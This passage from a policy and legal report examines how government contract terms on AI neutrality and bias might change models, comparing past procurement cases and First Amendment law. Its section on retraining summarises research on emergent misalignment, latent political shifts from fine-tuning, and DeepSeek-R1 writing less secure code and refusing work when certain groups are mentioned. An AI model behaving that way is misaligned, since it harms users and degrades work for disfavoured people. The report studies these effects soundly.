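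If the demands did become incompatible, the decision rule would favour the buyer with the larger threat. In the table's example with an expensive separate version, S is $300 million and L is $200 million. Suppose Washington threatens a $1 billion penalty and California threatens only to end a $30 million contract. Changing the general model to suit Washington would cost the developer $230 million, including the lost California contract. Changing it to suit California would cost $1.2 billion, so the developer would side with Washington.

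California would have more influence if other states joined it. If two other states with $50 million contracts shared its position, changing the general model to suit Washington would cost the developer $330 million, more than building a separate federal version. Disagreement between buyers can therefore protect the general model if the developer can afford to build separate versions and the contracts of the buyers who want the model left alone are worth enough in total.

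Lawyers who advise contractors expect California's terms to spread. Ropes & Gray argues that companies that build compliance systems for California typically use them everywhere, and The Government Contractor (2026) predicts effects on AI policies at "a national or global level". This is plausible for policy documents, which companies can easily reuse, but less certain for a model's answers, because changing them for everyone could put off other customers, including the federal government.

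### What else changes when a developer retrains

The rule assumes that developers can change a model's values precisely. Experiments on fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples, give reason to doubt this.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20 per cent of replies to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of replies to a broader set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered.

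One explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would write such answers, then plays that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that the model had before any fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

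*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) attributes the effect more to excessive training. It found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually prevented it while preserving over 90 per cent of performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. It treats the cause as unresolved because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data. The explanations are partly compatible, since longer training could strengthen a character that the model can already produce.

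Meeting a neutrality requirement doesn't involve training on sabotaged code, so these experiments are only a loose guide. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat's *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) is a closer one. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with dry, factually defensible answers that named no parties or politicians. One version of the answers leaned right, another leaned left, and a third was balanced. They then asked about subjects the training hadn't covered, such as criminal justice and the environment, and had another model rate the replies on a left-right scale from 0 to 100.

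Training on right-leaning answers moved the model about 19 points to the right on these other subjects, and training on left-leaning answers moved it about 17 points to the left. Its score on a maths test changed by no more than one percentage point, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the political shift. Some replies became extreme. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained model produced the argument that real redistribution typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

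Training on the balanced answers also moved the model to the right. This may not be a fault, since models often start out somewhat left of centre and the training could have brought GPT-4.1 closer to the middle. But a developer that wanted balanced answers only on economics would also have changed the model's answers on crime, perhaps without checking them.

In another test, Graham and colleagues trained the model on 50 pieces of workplace advice that treated individual complaints as signs of structural problems. The training moved its answers on other subjects about 15 points to the left. A developer that used similar material to meet California's requirements on harmful bias could therefore fail a federal neutrality test on topics California had never mentioned.

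Several checks support the result. Judge models from three other providers gave nearly the same pattern of scores, and the effect also appeared in Google's smaller Gemma 3, though the shifts were only 4 points to the right and 9 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data roughly halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) found that training a model to support particular sports teams also changed its political answers, but it used only nine questions.

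Graham and colleagues also tried putting five of the training examples in the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning on them. This produced most of the intended shift on economics, and the right-leaning examples caused little of the unwanted shift on most other subjects. An agency that asks for a new system prompt is therefore much less likely to cause side effects than one that asks for retraining.

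### Political words and insecure code

A model trained to satisfy a government might also get worse at work unrelated to opinions. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The security company set 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the instructions, which said who the code was for or where they were based. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, collecting 30,250 replies per model. An AI judge scored the replies for security and was right about 91 per cent of the time on a sample that a person had also scored.

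When the instructions contained no added detail, 19 per cent of DeepSeek's programs had security flaws, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model that Lawfare cites. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent of DeepSeek's programs had severe flaws. It also wrote significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. DeepSeek refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

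The Tibet figure could be due to chance. Each variation had 250 replies, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 121 variations, one or two gaps that large could easily occur. But chance would not explain why the problems clustered around topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, and it can't explain the refusals.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write bad code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that this training led the model to associate these groups with something negative and behave worse when they were mentioned. But the model could also have picked up the association from its original training text. Telling these explanations apart would require running the same test on a version of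 R1 from before its political training, which CrowdStrike did not have.

China's rules are also far more demanding than the American ones. A requirement to uphold "core socialist values" gives a developer reason to train a model to avoid whole subjects, while GSA asks developers to make reasonable efforts to provide accurate and objective answers. Graham and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about a neutrality requirement because it compares the same model before and after training. But it used small, narrow datasets and models that don't reason before they answer. A large developer mixes political examples into a much broader training run and tests the result, so the side effects should be milder.

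The risk is greatest when an official wants a quick correction to a trained model. Under a clause like the Energy Department's, which lists retraining among its remedies, a vendor with a deadline might fine-tune the model on a few hundred approved answers. Any side effects would affect only the department's staff if the vendor fine-tuned a separate version, but if it changed the general model, they would affect everyone, and L would be higher than the developer had estimated. The department's paired-prompt tests might not reveal these side effects, because a model could argue both parties' cases equally well and still write worse code for an abortion clinic or a gun shop.

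## Earlier attempts to change companies through government contracts

American governments used contracts to change how companies behave long before language models were sold. In four such cases, officials tried to influence whom firms hired, how telephones encrypted calls, which industries banks served and what diversity programmes employers ran. The cases differ in whether suppliers complied, whether the change spread beyond the contract and what it cost.

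### Affirmative action and hiring

In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against discrimination in employment. A firm with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to write a plan for every site it owned and update it every year, so a retail chain with a single federal contract had to write plans for all its stores. Each plan compared the share of minority workers in each type of job with their share of the qualified local workforce, and set goals for closing any gap. The firm had to make a good-faith effort to meet these goals.

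Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, measured the order's effect using the forms on which larger private employers report the race of their staff, for the years 1978 to 2004. Simply comparing contractors with other firms could mislead, because firms that expect to hire more Black workers may be readier to seek contracts. Miller instead followed the same sites before and after their firm first became a contractor, with sites that never had a contractor as their owner for comparison. His main sample contained 36,030 sites whose firms gained contractor status and later lost it. He estimated this equation:

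Black share(i,t) = α(i) + λ(r,t) + γX(i,t) + Σ θ(j)D(j,i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here i is a site and t is a year. The term α covers the site's permanent differences from other sites, λ covers changes common to its region r that year, X is the site's size, and ε is the unexplained remainder. D equals 1 when the year is j years from the firm's first contract, so θ(j) is the change in the site's Black share since the year before that contract. If the method works, θ should be close to zero for years before the contract.

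Miller found that the Black share of employees was flat before a firm became a government contractor, then rose from about 13.5 per cent by an average of 0.8 percentage points over the next five years. That is eight more Black employees at a site with 1,000 workers. In the five years after a firm stopped being a contractor, the share rose by another 0.8 points, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later.

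The hope of another contract doesn't seem to explain why firms kept their new hiring patterns. Former contractors were about as likely to win a contract as firms that had never had one, and the effect lasted equally long whether or not they won another. Miller suggests that the order led firms to invest in better ways of finding and judging applicants, such as job tests and links with schools, which they then had no reason to abandon. He can't rule out other explanations, such as employers changing their minds about Black applicants. Either way, the new hiring patterns probably cost firms little, since firms kept them after the obligation ended.

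The government rarely used its strongest penalty, barring a company from further work. More than 500,000 companies held federal contracts between 1972 and 2001, and by 2001 officials had barred only 43.

Light enforcement may eventually have made the order ineffective. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) applied Miller's approach to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on the share of minority workers or on hiring. It also found no effect when comparing contracts above and below the $50,000 threshold, or when looking only at firms that fell well short of their local benchmark. The paper attributes this to poor compliance, and notes that the enforcement agency lost 28 per cent of its staff between 2001 and 2010. But even the firms the agency audited did not measurably change, so more audits of the same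 kind might not have helped. The paper is a draft that was still being revised. Its period barely overlaps with Miller's, so both results could be right.

Companies can also follow a government's lead without any contract. Since the 1990s, nine states have banned affirmative action in their own agencies and public universities. In *Regulatory Spillover and Workplace Racial Inequality*, Zhang (2022) studied 11,311 firms and found that racial progress slowed at private employers after these bans, even though the bans did not apply to them. Zhang suggests that sceptical executives felt freer to do less. However, changing public attitudes in those states may have caused both the bans and the slowdown.

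### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police listen with legal authorisation, normally a court order. Each chip would have its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy. Every call would carry data identifying the chip, so police with authorisation could obtain both halves of its key, combine them and decode the call.

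The administration encouraged companies to adopt the Clipper chip but did not make it compulsory. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) directed officials to write a federal standard for buying devices that contained the chip, ordered the Justice Department to buy some of these devices, and told the attorney general to ask manufacturers to install the chip. Export rules added pressure because US law treated encryption as a munition and required a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. The administration presented Clipper as a strong product that companies could export.

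At first, the promise of government purchases persuaded AT&T to change the product it offered to all customers. In 1992 the company had announced a telephone encryption device that gave the government no special access. Blaze, who worked at AT&T at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the company switched to the government's Clipper chip after the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the devices at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model.

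The change did not last. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that by early 1996 AT&T had four versions on sale and had sold 10,000 to 15,000 units in all. The version that relied on Clipper alone sold mainly to government customers, and two of the other three did not contain the chip, so AT&T had in effect created a separate government version. In 1994 Blaze had shown that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while defeating the government's access, so police could not rely on it.

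The federal Clipper standard did little to help, because even agencies could ignore it. An earlier encryption standard had greatly benefited the industry, but the National Research Council notes that the Clipper standard conflicted with what companies were already doing.

Export licences had a much stronger effect on encryption than government purchases did. Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* says that manufacturers often made only the weaker version, which they could export. The developer's decision rule predicts this outcome when a separate version is expensive.

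In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they promised to build products that let authorised parties recover the keys. Companies had to show progress every six months or risk losing their licence. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop such systems. It grew to more than fifty members, but the administration soon gave up the policy.

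Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people involved and concluded that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that it would lose foreign markets. Foreign customers had alternatives, since an industry survey in 1993 counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. Stewart Baker, then the National Security Agency's general counsel, says that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's argument. Richard George, a former technical director at the agency, gives more weight to court rulings against the export rules. Interviews with so few people about events more than twenty years earlier can't settle the question, but AT&T's sales suggest that few private customers wanted a telephone whose calls the government could decrypt.

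In 1998 a presidential advisory panel reported that export controls had also helped competing encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel. The federal standard remained in place for many years after the policy ended, until the government retired it as obsolete in 2015, according to *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip*.

### Texas and the banks

In 2021 Texas barred its cities and towns from contracting with banks that limit their business with the fossil fuel or firearms industries. Cities need banks to underwrite their bonds, which means the banks buy new bonds and resell them to investors. Five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market. They had handled about 35 per cent of the debt, according to the finance professor Daniel Garrett in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*.

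*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) estimates the cost of the laws by comparing local governments that had relied on the five departing banks with those that had mostly used banks that stayed. A general rise in interest rates would affect both groups, so a larger rise in borrowing costs for the first group is evidence of the laws' effect.

Quartz's *Texas anti-ESG stance is costing municipalities millions* puts that extra rise in interest rates at 0.41 percentage points on average. A city that borrowed $100 million would pay about $410,000 more in the first year. With fewer banks bidding, cities also sold more of their bonds through negotiation, which tended to cost them more than auctions. Garrett and Ivanov estimated that Texas borrowers would pay $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on about $32 billion of bonds issued in the first eight months.

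The method assumes that costs for the two groups would otherwise have moved together. The estimate could be too low, because losing five bidders may also have raised costs for cities that had not relied on them. It could be too high for later years, because the remaining banks had only eight months to expand.

InvestmentNews' *Texas anti-ESG laws costing state more than $700M, study says* reports a later, larger estimate, and Garrett said he was slightly surprised at how close it came to his own. Supporters of the laws reject such figures. *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working* (2024), an advocacy paper, disputes a cost study by the foundation of a Texas business association and describes the argument that states need these laws to protect their oil and gas industries. That argument gives a reason to accept the cost of the laws but doesn't show that the cost is small.

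The condition had a clearer effect on other governments than on the banks. Florida and Oklahoma passed similar laws, while California, Vermont and Connecticut encouraged investors to sell their fossil fuel holdings, so a national bank could not satisfy every state. Texas governments owe roughly $300 billion of the $4 trillion in outstanding US municipal bonds, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Texas Tax*, so a bank that left the Texas market kept access to more than 90% of the national one.

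### Certifying that diversity programmes are lawful

In January 2025 President Trump repealed Johnson's order and told agencies to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke federal anti-discrimination law. Judge Adam Abelson in Baltimore soon blocked the requirement. He found that it probably violated free speech protections, according to Constangy's *Court lifts nationwide injunction on Trump's DEI orders*.

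The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews his decisions, paused that ruling and then rejected it on 6 February 2026. It held that a challenge to the order as a whole was unlikely to succeed, because the certification covered only programmes that were already illegal. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit's Narrow Ruling on Anti-DEI Executive Orders* notes that the court did not say which programmes were illegal.

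In March 2026, Trump signed another order, which requires a contract clause against "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The National Law Review says this means treating people differently by race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, contracting and access to programmes. As in OMB's memo on AI, the terms make compliance material to payment. Officials had until 24 July to try to add the clause to existing contracts. If a contractor refused, officials were to consider ending its contract, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Deviation Implementing EO 14398*.

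Groups representing university faculty and minority business owners sued, and on 14 October Abelson declined to block the new order. The judge read it as prohibiting only intentional discrimination that federal law already forbids, according to Wiessner (2026), *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*. Democracy Forward, which represents the groups, welcomed that reading. It said the judge had also confirmed that the order applies only to work on the contract that contains the clause, whereas Johnson's order covered the whole firm. The government has asked the court to dismiss a separate pending suit by 19 states and Washington, DC, according to Law360's *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*.

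There is much less evidence about what companies did. The CHRO Association's *Federal Court Permanently Lifts Block on Anti-DEI Executive Order* says the Fourth Circuit's decision increased the pressure on companies to end their DEI efforts, but does not report how many have done so. IBM settled with the government while denying the factual allegations. The settlement shows that IBM preferred to pay rather than fight, but provides little evidence about whether its programmes were unlawful.

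The wording gives companies a reason to do more than the law requires. Suppose a contractor runs one mentoring scheme that admits only Black engineers and another that is open to everyone but advertised at historically Black colleges. The clause clearly targets the first, while the second is probably lawful. A cautious contractor might still drop both, because it could lose its contracts if it made a mistake. Researchers measuring this response would have to separate it from the effect of repealing Johnson's order, because the repeal also ended the requirement that contractors set hiring goals.

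### What the cases suggest about AI

The table lists Clipper purchases and encryption export licences separately because they had such different effects.

| Means of pressure | Suppliers' alternatives | How officials could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action duties | Give up federal work | Annual counts of staff by race | Lasting rise in Black employment to 2004; no effect found for 2000–2014 |
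| Clipper purchases | Private and foreign customers | Look for the chip | Government bought it; few others did |
| Encryption export licences | None for legal foreign sales of strong encryption | Test the product | Many firms sold weaker products at home too, until the policy collapsed |
| Texas bank laws | Bond markets in other states | Read the bank's policies | Five large banks left and cities paid more |
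| Diversity certification | Give up federal work | Investigate individual programmes | Not yet measured |

These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a supplier's alternatives matter more than the size of the government's order. AT&T could sell other telephones to private customers, and the banks could work in other states. No company could legally export strong encryption without a licence, so the export rules also changed the products companies sold at home. A government that is the dominant buyer has similar power, because its suppliers have nowhere else to sell.

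Being the dominant customer matters less when companies can comply cheaply. Half the sites in Miller's main sample were in retail, where the federal government is rarely the main customer, yet the firms changed their hiring. Measurable requirements also help, but only if officials enforce them. Officials could easily have checked a telephone for a Clipper chip, and they had decades of hiring data when the effect of affirmative action apparently disappeared.

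By these standards, an ordinary federal contract gives officials limited power over a large AI developer with many private customers. A supply chain risk designation gives them more, because it can also drive government contractors away from the developer. Neutrality terms are most likely to change a developer's general model when the developer can comply cheaply or wanted the change anyway. Otherwise, judging by AT&T's telephones, government customers will probably get their own version. The Texas case suggests that agencies that exclude some developers may pay higher prices to the rest.

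The comparison with hiring fails mainly because staff are easier to count than values. If 140 of a firm's 1,000 workers are Black, two honest inspectors will both report 14 per cent, even if they disagree about which local workers are qualified and therefore about what the figure should be. But testers who score political neutrality differently can honestly rank the same two models in opposite order. Lending is harder to judge than hiring, but officials can still check a bank's written policies and loan records, whereas they can't look up a model's values.

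Changes to a model may also be easier to undo than changes to a workforce, since a new employee can stay for decades but a developer can delete a system prompt on the day a contract ends. If Miller is right about why hiring changed permanently, neutrality terms could have a more lasting effect on how developers test their models than on the models themselves. A company that has built paired-prompt tests for the Energy Department has little reason to discard them when the contract expires.

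The diversity certification most resembles the AI order, since both use disputed political terms and expose contractors to liability under the False Claims Act. But the certification refers to existing anti-discrimination law, so contractors can consult decades of court decisions about what counts as discrimination. AI developers have no comparable case law on whether a chatbot's answer about systemic racism is an "ideological judgment".

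## Where the law limits conditions on contracts and permits

The First Amendment bars the US government from dictating what private people and companies say. Officials sometimes try to get the same result by making a contract or other benefit depend on what the recipient says. Lawyers call such a demand an unconstitutional condition, and a court can strike it down even if the recipient had no right to the benefit. But the government also has to choose what it pays for, and in decades of rulings, courts have struggled to distinguish those choices from unconstitutional conditions.

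### What the money pays for and what it leaves alone

A government does not have to be neutral when it speaks for itself. It can run an anti-smoking campaign without paying for the tobacco industry's reply, and it can hire private organisations to deliver its message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred federally funded family-planning projects from advocating abortion. Clinics could still advocate it through separate projects funded with other money.

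The U.S. Supreme Court limited the government's power to attach conditions to funding in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013). Congress had offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups wanted to stay neutral, partly because condemning prostitution would make it harder to work with prostitutes. The justices struck the condition down by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme funds from those that use the funding to control speech outside it. A separate rule already stopped the groups from spending the money on promoting prostitution, so the pledge could only be controlling their speech outside the programme.

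Roberts compared the pledge with several earlier conditions:

| Case | Condition | What recipients could still do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regan* (1983) | Tax-exempt charities may not lobby substantially | Lobby through a separate organisation | Upheld |
| *League of Women Voters* (1984) | Subsidised public broadcasters may not air editorials | No editorials at all, even with private money | Struck down |
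| *Rust* (1991) | Funded family-planning projects may not advocate abortion | Advocate it through separate projects | Upheld |
| *American Library Association* (2003) | Libraries with internet subsidies must install filters | Offer unfiltered access without the subsidy | Upheld |
| *Alliance for Open Society* (2013) | Funded groups must oppose prostitution | Express other views only through affiliates | Struck down |

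Allowing groups to speak through separate affiliates did not make the pledge lawful, because a group can't profess a belief itself and disown it through an affiliate without what Roberts called "evident hypocrisy". He admitted that the line between a programme and what lies outside it is "hardly clear", since officials can define a programme to include whatever condition they like.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the line had little to do with free speech. He argued that the government may choose partners who believe in its aims, and that a group that disagrees can decline the money. But he defended only conditions relevant to the programme, so under his principle the government could not bar a company from defence contracts for refusing to condemn prostitution.

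The government's strongest precedent is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Many law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress responded with a law that withheld certain federal funds from an entire university if any part of it denied recruiters equal access. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. It reasoned that Congress could have directly required the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. It also found that the schools were not speaking when they hosted interviews and that they remained free to criticise the military.

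An "any lawful use" term looks much like the rule in *FAIR*. The government asks for access to a service, and the developer remains free to condemn how the government uses it. The comparison weakens if the term also requires the developer to remove refusals from the model, because the government is then asking for different answers as well as access.

### Punishing a contractor or its partners

The government also may not end a contract to punish the contractor for what it says. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler in Kansas lost his county contract after he criticised the commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake* (1996), an Illinois city stopped calling a towing company whose owner had refused to support the mayor's re-election. The Supreme Court held in both cases that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation,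 much as it protects public employees. A government can still win if it would have ended the contract anyway, or if its interests as a buyer outweigh the value of the speech.

*Umbehr* concerned an existing business relationship, and the Supreme Court left open whether a bidder for new work has the same protection. A developer that loses its contract because its chief executive criticised the president therefore has a clearer claim than a start-up whose first bid fails for the same reason.

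In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it, and had offered one of them leniency over unrelated violations. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use threats. An agency could thus stop buying a chatbot because its answers are poor, but it couldn't use the threat of an investigation to make a cloud company stop hosting the chatbot's developer.

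These protections cover a company's essays, interviews and lobbying whether or not a chatbot's answers count as speech. Their weakness is that the company must prove why officials acted, and the two Anthropic rulings differed on that point.

### Whether a model's answers are its developer's speech

A developer that objects to a neutrality term has a harder task, because it has to show that shaping a model's answers is a form of expression. The best support comes from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Texas law that stopped large social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Texas said the platforms were silencing conservatives, and Trump makes a similar complaint about chatbots. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that choosing and ranking other people's posts is expressive, and that a state may not interfere with private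 speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

Kagan relied on the platforms' published standards, in which staff had set out the kinds of speech and the viewpoints they did not want to promote. A model specification is a similar document. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which supported Anthropic in California, argues that people at the company chose Claude's training data, wrote its constitution and trained it to follow certain values. On this view, a demand to remove those values is a demand that Anthropic say something it doesn't believe. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) goes further and argues that the outputs themselves are plainly expressive, because words are still speech when a new technology strings them together.

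In *Moody*, Kagan also noted that the Supreme Court could not have decided *FAIR* on the same ground if the recruiting law had affected what happened in law school classes. A term about access to a model resembles the recruiting law, while a term about how the model answers questions on race or climate policy is closer to a rule on what professors teach.

But *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that give users whatever they seem to want, without applying any standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets a language model decide what is hateful. She doubted whether any person would then have made an expressive choice. She also noted that foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a developer based in China or France might be unable to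 claim this protection at all.

A chatbot writes sentences that no employee has seen, so in that respect it is less like a newspaper editor than a social media feed is. But it is more like an editor in that its developer trains it to phrase answers according to company standards, whereas a platform mostly arranges what strangers wrote.

The first court to face the question of whether chatbot output is speech did not decide it. The family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, sued Character.AI, the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled without an answer, and thinks that many chatbot outputs deserve protection. *The Listener’s First Amendment*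 points out that Conway did let the company assert its users' right to receive what the chatbot produced. A developer could use the same argument against a neutrality term, claiming that it deprives the public of answers they want to read. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, warns that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration.

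If courts follow *Moody*, developers' deliberate choices will have the best claim to protection. This is a problem for the executive order, because its rule on encoding judgments applies only to those a developer makes intentionally. For example, a developer that instructs its model to recommend carbon taxes has chosen to send that message. The government could more easily demand the removal of a slant that the model picked up from its training text, because nobody chose to express it. The Energy Department's clause covers both deliberate and accidental slant, so it may be easier to defend when applied to the accidental kind.

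Courts will probably protect the choices a written specification makes about how a model should handle disputed questions. They have less reason to protect a model's output when it sorts satellite images or fills in a database, because that output conveys no recognisable view.

### Three versions of a neutrality term

Suppose courts do treat a developer's choices as expression. Whether a neutrality term is lawful then depends on what it covers.

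A term that covers only the answers an agency's staff and website visitors receive is close to the abortion rule upheld in *Rust* and the library filter requirement the Supreme Court also upheld, because the developer can still sell a different chatbot to everyone else. A chatbot on a health department's website also speaks for the department, which could require it to promote the administration's health policy. The complaint that Trump's order singles out DEI is therefore weaker legally than politically when applied to such a term.

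This is the main reason to expect the order to survive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025) excerpts an essay in which Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, judged the order "likely constitutional." In *Vast procurement powers of US on display*, Hughes (2025) expected the order to raise First Amendment questions but noted that the government may send a message through its spending.

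The law limits the conditions an agency can set even on its own purchases. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped federally funded lawyers from challenging welfare laws on behalf of poor clients, because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. If an agency paid for a chatbot that helped people appeal benefit decisions, an order to leave out their best arguments could fail for the same reason.

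A contract term that required a developer to train its public model in a particular way would be much harder to defend. Like the ban on editorials, it would leave the developer nowhere to express its own views. The government would also be using a contract to impose the kind of control that Texas could not impose by law.

No current federal term openly demands this. Trump's order and GSA's October clause refer to how a model is developed or trained, but only for the product an agency buys. However, the same model usually serves everyone else too. The Brennan Center gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT about climate change and probably gets much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

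Government lawyers can reply that such side effects are the developer's own choice. Buyers often specify how suppliers must make things, and federal specifications have changed products sold to the public before. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how Congress required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain a separate federal line, so the standard spread through the commercial market. If that requirement is lawful, an effect on the public can't by itself make a condition unconstitutional. A developer that objects can build a separate version or decline the contract, and Roberts himself wrote that declining the money is the usual remedy.

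The developer's best answer is that these alternatives may be impractical. When the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying rule in *Regan*, it noted that running two organisations was not "unduly burdensome". A developer faces a much heavier burden if a separate version would cost ten times what the contract brings in, especially if refusing could also get it excluded from other work. An accessibility standard also doesn't tell a company which opinions its product may express.

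The cost of a separate version therefore matters legally as well as commercially. A judge would probably accept a term if the developer could meet it by adding a system prompt to the agency's copy. A term that in practice forced the developer to retrain the public model would be at serious risk of being struck down, even if it mentioned only the agency's purchase.

A condition is safest legally when it requires only documents. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services, as long as the requirement was not unduly burdensome. The Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) describes how two appeals courts applied that test to laws requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post. The Eleventh Circuit thought explaining millions of decisions a day was too burdensome, while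 the Fifth Circuit thought the platforms could expand a complaints process they already ran. OMB's memo calls for a few documents about each model, so it should pass the test as either court applied it.

A request would be more legally doubtful if it made a vendor list the "ideological judgments" in its model, because the vendor would have to describe the model in the government's disputed terms. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism. A vendor that hands over its existing specification and system prompt doesn't face that problem. But if an official rejects the model because of an opinion in those documents, the vendor can challenge the rejection.

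### What the president may use purchasing for

Even a condition that respects free speech needs a legal basis. Presidents usually base broad purchasing rules on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets them set policies to make federal buying economical and efficient. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that broke his wage and price guidelines. The court found a close enough connection to economy and efficiency because lower prices would save the government money.

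In September 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. His lawyers argued that vaccinated workers would take fewer sick days and so make contracts cheaper to perform. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled that he had probably exceeded his power. The Fifth Circuit warned that, by the same reasoning, a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with Biden, but the court vacated the panel's decision after he ended the mandate in May 2023. The Supreme Court never decided whether he had the power to impose it.

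Trump's neutrality order has a closer connection to purchasing than the vaccine mandate did, because accuracy is a quality of the product itself. An agency that relies on false answers wastes money. The connection is weaker for political neutrality, and it depends on the task. A slanted summary of a tax bill makes a budget analyst's work worse, but a model's answers about systemic racism don't affect its usefulness if it only checks software for errors. A rule about models that agencies don't buy would have almost no connection to economical purchasing.

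Proskauer's *Trump Order Prohibiting Contractors Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities Challenged in Federal Lawsuit* reports that critics of Trump's diversity order for contractors have also argued that it exceeds this Act. AI developers have another statutory argument, because Congress has told agencies since 1994 to prefer commercial products where practicable and to buy them largely on ordinary commercial terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) relied on those laws when it accused the Department of Defense of turning a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding. The preference doesn't forbid special requirements, but it gives an agency a reason to justify a custom-trained model when the standard one would do.

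### When a state buyer acts as a regulator

The First Amendment binds states too, so a California term on "harmful bias" has to pass the same tests as a federal term on neutrality. Federal law also overrides conflicting state regulation, even if the state calls that regulation a purchasing decision.

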